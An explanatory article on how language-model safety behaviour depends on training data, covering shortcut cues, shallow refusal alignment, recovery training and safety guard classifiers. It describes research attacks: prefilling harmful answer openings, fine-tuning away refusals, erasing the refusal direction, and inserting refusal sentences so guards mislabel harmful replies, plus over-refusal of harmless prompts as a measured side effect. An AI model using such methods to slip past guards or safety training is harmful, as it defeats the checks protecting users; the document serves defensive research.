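# Tracing a Language Model's Safety Behavior to the Patterns in Its Training Data

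## What it means for a safety behavior to rest on a pattern in the data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Companies and research groups turn these networks into chat models, which answer questions and carry out requests, and try to make them safe as well as useful. Safety behavior here means a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, to answer honestly, or to act with caution. Developers collect examples of these behaviors, adjust the weights until the model's output resembles the examples, and then test the result, rather than writing the behaviors as program code.

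A model may refuse to help with a poisoning because it learned something about harm in training, or because the request contains words that happened to go with refusals in the training examples. Both explanations predict the same refusals on those examples. They predict different responses to a harmful request that lacks those words or a harmless request that contains them.

### Where refusals, honesty and caution enter

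Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and produces more quiz questions, because quiz questions in its training text usually appear one after another.

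Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge, or they can train the chat model on the pairs directly with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. In many current recipes, a program assigns the score, for instance by checking a mathematical answer.

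The training stages use very different amounts of data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a "midtraining" stage on selected material added 100 billion. The SFT data for the chat version contain about two million conversations, well under a thousandth of the pretraining text.

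Refusals come mostly from that small part. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark, to successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and had another language model judge the answers. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose with DPO, and was 3.9% in the final version, after RL.

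The origin of honesty is less clear-cut. In the 8-billion-parameter model of *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe from the same institute, preference training raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs, from 46.8 to 56.1. The same stage lowered the average safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examines another aspect of honesty, whether a model gives way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. The study presented a verdict on a moral question as the model's own answer, followed it with a user's objection, and recorded whether the model changed its verdict, across 741 saved versions of 30 models. In most of the 30, the average amount of yielding was already present before post-training, but the pattern of which questions a model yields on developed during SFT and DPO.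 Two models built on the same base can therefore have similar averages and give way on different questions.

Cautious behavior can start even earlier, in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them bad, such as grabbing resources or deceiving someone. A model pretrained on ordinary web text picked the bad action 45% of the time. When documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the training text, the rate was 9%. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The effect also held on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents (40% against 6%), which is evidence against plain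 memorization. What the model learned is still unclear, because one language model wrote all the questions and the good option may have had a recognizable style.

### Two rules that fit the same data

That last doubt is an instance of a general problem, which is that a model can learn a shortcut, a rule that relies on a superficial cue instead of a deep regularity. A superficial cue is a feature, such as a phrase, a length or a format, that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. A deep regularity holds across many contexts because it follows from what makes the answer right, such as the harmful purpose of a request that should be refused. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcuts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating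 Refusal Triggers* that safety training ties refusals to the harmless wording in harmful examples as well as to the harmful wording, so the model then refuses innocent requests that contain the same harmless wording.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 prompts. Half are harmful, and every harmful prompt contains the same cue, the phrase "without anyone noticing". The other half are harmless and lack the phrase. The table shows this dataset, a slightly altered one, and the results of applying two candidate rules to each kind of prompt.

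| Kind of prompt | Original set | Altered set | "Refuse if harmful" | "Refuse if the cue is present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cue present | 500 | 490 | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless, cue absent | 500 | 490 | answers | answers |
| Harmful, cue absent | 0 | 10 | refuses | answers (wrong) |
| Harmless, cue present | 0 | 10 | answers | refuses (wrong) |

Both rules are right on all 1,000 prompts in the original set. Only prompts in the two empty cells can distinguish them, so more data of the same make-up won't help, and neither will a test set from the same source. The altered set has 20 prompts in those cells. The cue rule gets all 20 wrong but the other 980 right, and its score of 98% would pass for a good result on most safety benchmarks. A new test of 100 prompts with the altered set's make-up has about a 13% chance of including none from those cells. A third rule, which follows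 the cue but memorizes the 20 exceptions, would score 100% on the altered set and still fail on new harmful prompts without the phrase.

This situation is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper documents cases, from medical imaging to language processing, in which such models behave very differently once deployed.

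Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a laboratory version of the two-rule problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing marks, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training data. The researchers then tested them on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each mark but are not properly nested. Some models rejected these strings, some accepted them, and a small group looked only at the first symbol. Among models with two or three layers, the random starting weights alone could lead a model to one rule or the other.

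### Which rule training tends to prefer

If the data don't determine how a model treats new inputs, something else must. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model's internal structure does, and that the structure of the data shapes this internal structure. Part of its case is that networks learn "deeper" patterns, those that explain more of the variation in the data, earlier and hold them more stably. The cleanest evidence is mathematical. Deep linear networks, a simplified kind that permits exact analysis, learn the strongest correlations between input and output first, and these correlations are the most robust. A similar result holds for infinitely wide networks. Experiments show that small language models learn pairs of adjacent words first, then longer sequences, and only later structures such as nested parentheses.

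A pattern can be deep in this sense without being the right one for a model to learn. Those small language models learn word pairs first, and few people would call word pairs the essence of language. In the 1,000-prompt example, the cue explains the refusals as well as harm does, so by this measure it is just as deep. A pattern learned early isn't necessarily right either. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, through safety fine-tuning and found that it went through an early phase of refusing harmless prompts too. The claim does support the narrower expectation that a pattern accounting for a lot of the data will be hard to remove, whether or not anyone wanted it there.

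Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a warning that goes further than underspecification. Even when the data do favor the right solution, training may settle on a simpler wrong one. They take the argument from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which data gradually shift probability among possible settings of the weights. Let U be the settings near a simple, wrong solution, and V the settings near a complex, right one. After n training examples the odds between them are roughly

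log [ p(U) / p(V) ] ≈ n · Δℓ + log n · Δλ

Here ℓ is the average loss, which measures how badly a solution fits the data. Δℓ is the loss of the right solution minus that of the wrong one, and it is negative because the right solution fits better. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. A solution has a low λ if many changes to the weights barely affect its performance. Δλ is also right minus wrong, and it is positive because the right solution is more complex. A positive total means that the simple, wrong solution is more probable.

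As an invented example, suppose that on the altered set the cue rule has a loss higher by 0.05 and a λ lower by 10 than the harm rule. With 1,000 examples the sum is −50 + 69 = 19, which heavily favors the cue rule, although it fits the data less well. The two rules are tied at roughly 1,460 examples, and by 2,000 the sum is −24, which favors the harm rule. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so with enough data the better-fitting rule is preferred. On the original set, though, Δℓ is zero, so only the complexity term remains, and more data of the same kind strengthen the preference for the simpler rule.

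It is uncertain how far this carries over to real training. The formula describes Bayesian inference with many examples, while developers train models by gradient descent, adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers in which gradient descent did approach a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one memorized its examples, so a preference for simplicity is not always a problem. The argument also assumes that the cue is simpler than the concept of harm. That is surely true for an untrained network, but a pretrained model has already learned from a lot of text about harm, so using the concept may add very little complexity.

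*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives better evidence that the make-up of the data can determine which rule a model learns when two rules both fit. Wang and Murfet, who also worked on *You Are What You Eat*, returned to the parentheses task. They estimated which training strings would make each solution more complex, added strings of those kinds, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data. On the original data, the models rejected badly ordered strings 31% of the time on average. One addition lowered this to 0.4%, with all 100 models learning to count, and another raised it to about 50%. Both rules give the same label to every added string, so none of the additions belonged in the empty cells of the table. In safety training, the choice of ordinary, uncontroversial examples may therefore influence which rule a model learns, without any sign of this in its training score.

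### Whether testing is enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing models may not be enough, because AI systems will operate in conditions far from those of their training. They acknowledge that machine learning reached its present state with almost no theory of how models generalize, and that the empirical methods of alignment may keep working just as well. But they point out that engineers built steam engines by tinkering only until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and thermodynamics became necessary, and that nobody could run a nuclear power plant safely by trial and error.

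The analogy is only suggestive, and it doesn't show that testing will fail for language models. Li and colleagues found out which rule each of their models followed by testing it with 1,000 well-chosen strings. A developer who suspects that a model relies on the phrase "without anyone noticing" can likewise write prompts for the two empty cells in an afternoon. It's harder to know which cues to test. Ten possible cues, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations for harmful prompts and as many again for harmless ones, and a real prompt has far more than ten features. The practical reason to trace behavior back to data is that it can identify likely cues, which ordinary tests can then confirm or rule out.

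### Three ways of tracing a behavior

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior. One common tool is the influence function, a first-order estimate of how the behavior would change if a single example counted slightly more or less. Ranking examples this way doesn't fully explain the behavior, because a harmful request paired with a refusal has a purpose, a vocabulary, a length and a format, and a high rank doesn't show which of these the model picked up. First-order estimates also hold only for small changes. Wang and Murfet ran into this limit with the strings that raised the rejection rate to 50%. They had chosen the strings to make the counting solution more complex, but measurements showed that both solutions had become simpler, the nesting solution much more so. The models moved in the intended direction for a reason the estimate had not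 predicted.

A safety behavior can rest on a pattern in the sense that changing the data changes the behavior. To test this, a researcher alters the data, trains again and compares the results. The simplest version is leave-out retraining, which compares a model trained on the full data with one trained with the same settings on the data minus some subset. The difference in behavior is the effect of that subset, given the rest of the data. *Tulu 3* reports this test on its SFT data, in which 110,983 of 939,344 prompts concerned safety or other requests that a model should decline. Removing the dedicated safety sets lowered the average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and barely changed most other skills.

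This result is direct evidence that the safety data affected the model's behavior, and the drop is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Smaller differences need to be checked across several runs with different random seeds, because changing the seed easily changed the rule in the parentheses models. A null result can also mislead. If two subsets have the same effect on the model, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would change a lot. The 18.4-point drop also doesn't show what the model learned from those prompts, because removing them removes both the harmful content and any cue that appears with it. Separating the two requires counterfactual data that differs in only one respect, such as the same harmful requests without the suspect phrase.

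The computation needed for retraining sets a further limit. The SFT run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 32 processors six hours, or 192 processor-hours. Repeating it once for every prompt left out would take about 180 million processor-hours. Pretraining requires even more computation. Each of Tice and colleagues' models needed about 20,000 processor-hours. The base model of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took up about 47 of the 56 days of training, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Researchers therefore retrain for a few chosen subsets and rely on estimates for the rest.

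Mechanism grouping sorts examples by the internal computation that handles them, whatever their topic or wording. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. This list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones. This gave a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. Erasing that direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as listing the health benefits of yoga.

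A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from dangerous requests to questions too vague to answer, and found them clearly distinct. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect: refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The paper also used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components drawn from a large stock. These components are called SAE features, and ideally a person can say what each one responds to. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, others only for a particular topic or style.

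The refusal direction controls whether a model refuses, but this doesn't explain what activates it. The direction is found by a subtraction that compares harmful with harmless instructions, so it also includes any wording that goes with harm in those two sets, just as in the 1,000 prompts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. In two of the four models it examined, refusal appeared to draw on the harm signal. In a third, refusal drew on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. A model can therefore represent harm well and still base its refusals partly on something else.

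A shared mechanism also doesn't have to cause the behavior it accompanies. Li and colleagues found components in their parentheses models that tracked nesting, and the presence of these components predicted which models would apply the nesting rule to new strings. But disabling one common type made the models follow the rule more often, so components of that type had been working against the rule.

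## Refusal phrases taken as a sign of safety

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two open models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Such a phrase is a superficial cue, since a reply can apologize and then give harmful instructions. A chat model can learn to produce the phrase and little else, and a classifier that screens replies can learn to accept it as proof that the rest of the reply is harmless.

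### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues first tested the base versions of the two models, which had no safety training. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma-7B to 85.4%, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers started the reply with "I apologize" and let the model continue, both rates fell to about 14%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining that people who decline to do something rarely go on to do it. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making a few opening words more probable, without changing how the model continues from them.

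To check whether training takes this route, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. Both models receive the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer, and each gives a probability to every possible next token v. The divergence at position k is

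D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) · log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. As an invented example, suppose that only two openings are possible. The chat model gives the refusal 95% and the compliant opening 5%, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then about 2.0. If the models disagree further on only by 50–50 against 55–45, it is about 0.005.

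Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence between the chat model's and the base model's predictions along harmful answers to the 330 instructions. In both model families, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts its continuation much as the base model does. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Similar probabilities are only indirect evidence about behavior, so the researchers also tested what the chat model would write. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmfully when it wrote the whole answer itself, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. In another experiment, fine-tuning the same model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated the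 fine-tuning with a penalty that kept mainly the first five tokens close to their original probabilities, the rate was 4.6%. Protecting the opening preserved most of the refusals, as one would expect if they depended on it.

### Why the form of the answers matters

The training data contain almost no answers that begin with harmful content and then refuse. People who write example refusals for SFT refuse from the first word, because it would be strange to give half of a dangerous recipe and then decline. Reinforcement learning rarely adds such answers, because it scores the model's own replies. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write after one. These answers are an empty cell in the 1,000-prompt example, so "start every reply to a harmful request with a refusal" and "stop helping whenever the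 help is harmful" give the same results on all the data.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product to zero by reducing the first probability to zero, even if the second stays at 1.

It is less obvious why this happens when the model trains on whole refusals, which may be hundreds of tokens long. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an explanation based on the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. SFT adds up a loss of −log p over the tokens of the answer, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's raw score is p − 1. A refusal's first word, with p = 0.1 in a base model, therefore gets a push of 0.9, while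 a later word the model already expects, with p = 0.99, gets a push of 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove, for both SFT and DPO, that if the later tokens are nearly certain and the training steps are small enough, predictions late in the answer stay close to those of the base model.

Real refusals meet this condition only loosely. In two base Llama models, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that level the push is still half its maximum, and a long refusal has many such positions. The theorem therefore helps explain why training tends to be shallow, but doesn't prove that it must be. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a complementary reason based on gradient concentration. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the weights that handle those tokens receive gradient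 from many terms of the loss.

### Answers that recover from a bad start

If the missing combination causes the problem, adding it to the training data should help. Qi and colleagues built recovery examples, each made of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The examples read oddly because they switch to a refusal mid-answer. The researchers used 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. They left out the harmful answer half the time and otherwise included its first 1 to 100 tokens. They computed the loss only on the refusal, so the model learned to stop and not to produce the harmful part. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behavior.

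After this training, the rate at which Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. Attacks that alter the prompt instead of the reply became less effective too. On the benchmark AdvBench, the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of characters fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. General quality dropped slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model going from 51.8% to 49.5%.

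Further training on any safety data might have produced some of this gain. Lyu and colleagues separated the two explanations by fine-tuning the same chat model on the same harmful requests and refusals, once with harmful openings before the refusals and once without, with three runs of each. After 50 harmful tokens, the model trained on plain refusals failed 80.4% of the time, while the model trained with harmful openings failed 9.0% of the time. The two datasets are counterfactual data because they differ only in those openings, so the result shows that the form of the answers determines how far into a reply the safety behavior reaches.

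Training on recovery examples seems to teach the model to handle a wider set of situations more than it teaches a general rule for when to stop. In the same experiments, the recovery-trained model failed 20.9% of the time when the reply began with 100 harmful tokens. When the harmful text came at other points in the reply, it failed between 18.4% and 34.3% of the time, depending on the length of that text. A model trained on interruptions at random points failed only 2.7% to 5.9% of the time in those cases, but did no better than the recovery-trained model when the harmful text came first. Each model was most reliable on the pattern in its own training data.

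Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found the same limit with longer harmful openings. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests. A recovery-trained version refused 58.1%, but still failed to refuse about four in ten. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fine-tuned models on recovery examples while erasing the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so that the models had to learn to refuse without relying on it. They report that this reduced the success of six types of attack by about 95% across four model families.

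### What has changed since 2024

The problem persists in newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that the refusal rate of gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 harmful tokens. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released the same year, fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

These figures also depend on a shortcut, because the researchers counted a refusal when a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens. In a check on 50 hand-labeled replies, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that phrase matching caught 36% of true refusals, compared with 84% for a classifier model. Some of the replies that Zhang and colleagues counted as failures may therefore have been refusals worded differently. But the same method found nearly 100% refusals when no harmful text was in place, so missed refusals could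 explain the whole drop only if the method became much less accurate partway through a reply.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model at that point. In *FROM SHALLOW TO DEEP*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The probe was over 98% accurate at the end of the request but little better than chance after a compliant opening. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of the harmful intent decays. However, they trained the probe at one position and applied it at others, so it would also fail if the model still encoded the same information but in a different way.

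Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on replies of many lengths. They inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through each reply and took the activations there. These probes were more than 99.5% accurate across the model families they tried, though the task was easier because the harmful text was already there to detect. When they inserted the marker and let Claude Sonnet 4 continue, its refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The information needed for a refusal is evidently available late in a reply, but ordinary safety training doesn't teach the model to act on it there.

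In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a reply's opening governs the rest and make that opening more useful. Their models write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then an answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the answer. In test conversations where users spread a harmful request over several messages, the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. A version without the explicit decision lost more safety than any other variant and did worse than the original model against attacks written by people. However, refusals of harmless requests on the test set XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

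Common training data thus often produces shallow alignment, but other training can avoid it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout replies to harmful requests and low on general tasks. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment holds in selected models and settings but doesn't establish that post-training changes only style.

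### Counting labels and cues in a guard's training data

Many AI services add a guard, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked whether guards take refusal phrases as a sign that a response is harmless. They first audited two public training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, which label each response for whether it refuses and whether it is harmful. They counted how often these labels occur together in responses to harmful prompts.

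| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", as are all but 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train. A guard that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would be correct on 89% of the responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Training on the harmless responses that comply can teach a guard more than this rule, but no example in WildGuardMix teaches it to check a refusal for harmful content.

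The imbalance arises because developers often collect unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training. Gathering more natural replies would probably not help much, because few seem to open with a refusal phrase and then answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in model ratings, manually checked the replies that a phrase filter had flagged and found that all 54 that opened with a refusal phrase were real refusals. The only false matches were four substantive answers with the phrase in the middle.

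One weakness of the audit is that it counts refusal labels, not refusal phrases. Some labeling rules don't count a response as a refusal if it declines and then helps. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) explicitly gives its automated judge this rule, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. If the labelers of WildGuardMix followed a similar rule, the bottom cell would be empty by definition, and some of the 8,341 harmful responses could contain an apology. Counting the phrases themselves would settle this. *Safety Mirage* (2025) did a word-level count for VLGuard, a safety dataset with images and text, and found the word "what" in over 80% of the safe queries that receive an answer.

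### The insertion test

An imbalance in the data shows only that a shortcut would help a guard predict the labels. To find out whether guards had learned one, Feng and colleagues took the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, a separate test set, and added one sentence to each. They left the original words unchanged, so the correct label was still "harmful".

They used three refusal sentences, modeled on the most frequent refusals in WildGuardMix, and three control sentences. One control was an offer of the requested information, one was a remark that the topic involved safety considerations, and one was the statement that the capital of France is Paris. The controls were needed because adding any sentence might affect a guard's classification, and the one about safety tests whether mentioning the subject is enough to cause a flip. A flip means that the guard classified the original response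 as harmful and the altered one as unharmful. The table gives the percentage of all harmful responses that flipped when at least one of the three sentences was placed at the start.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
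| LlamaGuard3-1B | undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard-7B detected 67.4% of the harmful responses in their original form, so the refusal sentences undid more than half of its detections. The last two guards learned from data with more varied safe answers. Aegis2 added 5,200 synthetic ones, which include direct refusals, offers of other help, explanations of the possible harm and changes of subject. Both guards changed their verdicts on about 5% of responses, hardly more than for the controls.

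The guards, unlike the chat models, are affected by the sentence wherever it appears in a reply. On the Aegis2 test set, WildGuard-7B changed its verdict on 54.8% of harmful responses when the sentence was at the start, 56.4% when it was in the middle and 59.4% when it was at the end. This makes sense because a guard classifies a finished text, so the sentence can't steer what comes after it.

Feng and colleagues also gave WildGuard-7B fragments of the refusal sentences. The words "fulfill your request" alone caused no flips. "I cannot" flipped 4.6% of responses, and the complete sentence containing both fragments flipped 21.4%. An apology alone flipped 7.1%, and the same apology followed by a complete refusal flipped 37.7%. The researchers infer that the guard responds to how fully a refusal is expressed rather than to isolated keywords.

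Their other results show that completeness can't be the whole explanation. Another complete refusal, which declined in less formulaic words to give information or guidance, flipped only 7.1% of responses, while an apology with an unfinished refusal flipped 16.0%. Familiar wording probably matters too, because the sentences that flipped the most responses came from the most common refusals in the training set. Lengthening a fragment also brings it closer to a familiar sentence.

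Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. If the phrase changed the harm label only by making the guard classify the response as a refusal, both labels should change together. They did in 61.6% of WildGuard-7B's flips to "unharmful", but in only 18.6% of Qwen3Guard-8B's. In the remaining flips, the phrase changed the harm label while the guard still labeled the response as compliant.

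### Removing parts of the guard

Feng and colleagues next looked for the parts of each guard that produce the flips. They considered two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which are units in the layers that process each token separately. Every component gets a switch, and an optimization procedure divides the components into a group to keep and a group to remove, while the weights stay fixed. The loss has three terms:

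L = 10 · L_correct(kept) + 1 · L_shortcut(removed) + 10 · L_size(removed)

The first term is low if the guard, running with only the kept group, still gives its original answers on 150 ordinary examples, half of them refusals. The second is low if the guard, running with the removed group instead, repeats its mistaken verdicts on up to 300 responses with an inserted refusal. The third keeps the removed group small. For the two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning, both the correct and the mistaken examples contain a refusal sentence, so its presence alone doesn't distinguish them. Afterwards, the researchers set the weights of the removed components to zero.

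The average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4% across the seven guards not based on Aegis2. The optimization had used only sentences at the start of a response, but flips caused by sentences in the middle and at the end also became rarer, as did flips on two other test sets. The same components therefore seem to contribute to the shortcut wherever the phrase occurs. The removal covered 0.7% to 8.6% of components, which can still be tens of thousands of neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing only heads from WildGuard-7B left a flip rate of 16.0%. Removing only neurons brought the rate to zero but lowered the guard's F1 score, a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, from 75.9 to 41.6.

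Part of the improvement may come from a general shift toward "harmful" verdicts, which would make a guard flip less often whatever it had learned about refusals. After masking, LlamaGuard3-1B caught 77.3% of harmful responses, up from 64.2%, but its F1 score fell slightly, which implies that the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct dropped from about 70% to 56%. The same calculation gives a drop from 87% to 81% for WildGuard-7B and almost no change for Qwen3Guard-8B. A general shift toward "harmful" may explain much of the gain in LlamaGuard3-1B, but it can't explain why Qwen3Guard-8B's flip rate fell from 6.0% to zero.

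The guards mostly kept their ability to recognize real refusals. In the five that report refusals, the average share of true refusals identified fell from 98.9% to 96.9%, although in WildGuard-7B it fell from 98.0% to 93.1%. This suggests that much of the shortcut can be removed from a guard without removing its ability to recognize refusals, which is consistent with evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The separation is partial, and the search was designed to find it, since the loss rewarded preserving refusal recognition. The result shows that such a division of components exists, which is useful for repairing a guard, but it doesn't show that the guard itself keeps the two functions separate. It also doesn't identify which training examples produced the shortcut.

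### Whether the data caused the shortcut

The argument that the training data caused the flips rests on the order of the guards in the insertion test. Those trained on the unbalanced sets flipped most, and those trained on Aegis2 flipped least. But the guards also differ in size, base model, definitions of harm and whether they reason before they answer. Size clearly matters, since in the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's flip rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average. The closest match is between two guards with 8 billion parameters each. GuardReasoner-8B flipped 10.3 points more often for refusals than for controls, and the Llama Nemotron guard 0.3 points more often. Size doesn't explain that gap, but several of the other differences could.

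It is also unclear why the additions to Aegis2 worked. They are safe answers, many without a standard refusal, so a guard can learn from them that a response can be harmless without the phrase. But none of them puts the phrase in front of harmful content, so "a refusal is unharmful" remains a correct rule for all of them. Perhaps a guard that has to recognize many sorts of safe answer comes to rely less on any one sign. The rest of Aegis2 may also have already contained harmful responses with an apology in them, but Feng and colleagues' label counts can't confirm this because they cover only the other two datasets.

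Models can also pick up this association elsewhere. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose language models as judges of safety. They showed each judge a response and a copy that began with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. Nine judges preferred the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it was 97 points, where 100 means every time. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the version without the apology. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models, with the apology changing the win rate by at most 15 points. None of these judges was built as a guard, so a refusal phrase can look safe to a model that wasn't trained on WildGuardMix. Some of WildGuard-7B's shortcut may have been present before its guard training.

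Ordinary evaluation can miss the problem for the same reason that the cue rule could score 98% in the 1,000-prompt example. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that closer agreement with human labels didn't reliably go with greater resistance to such cues.

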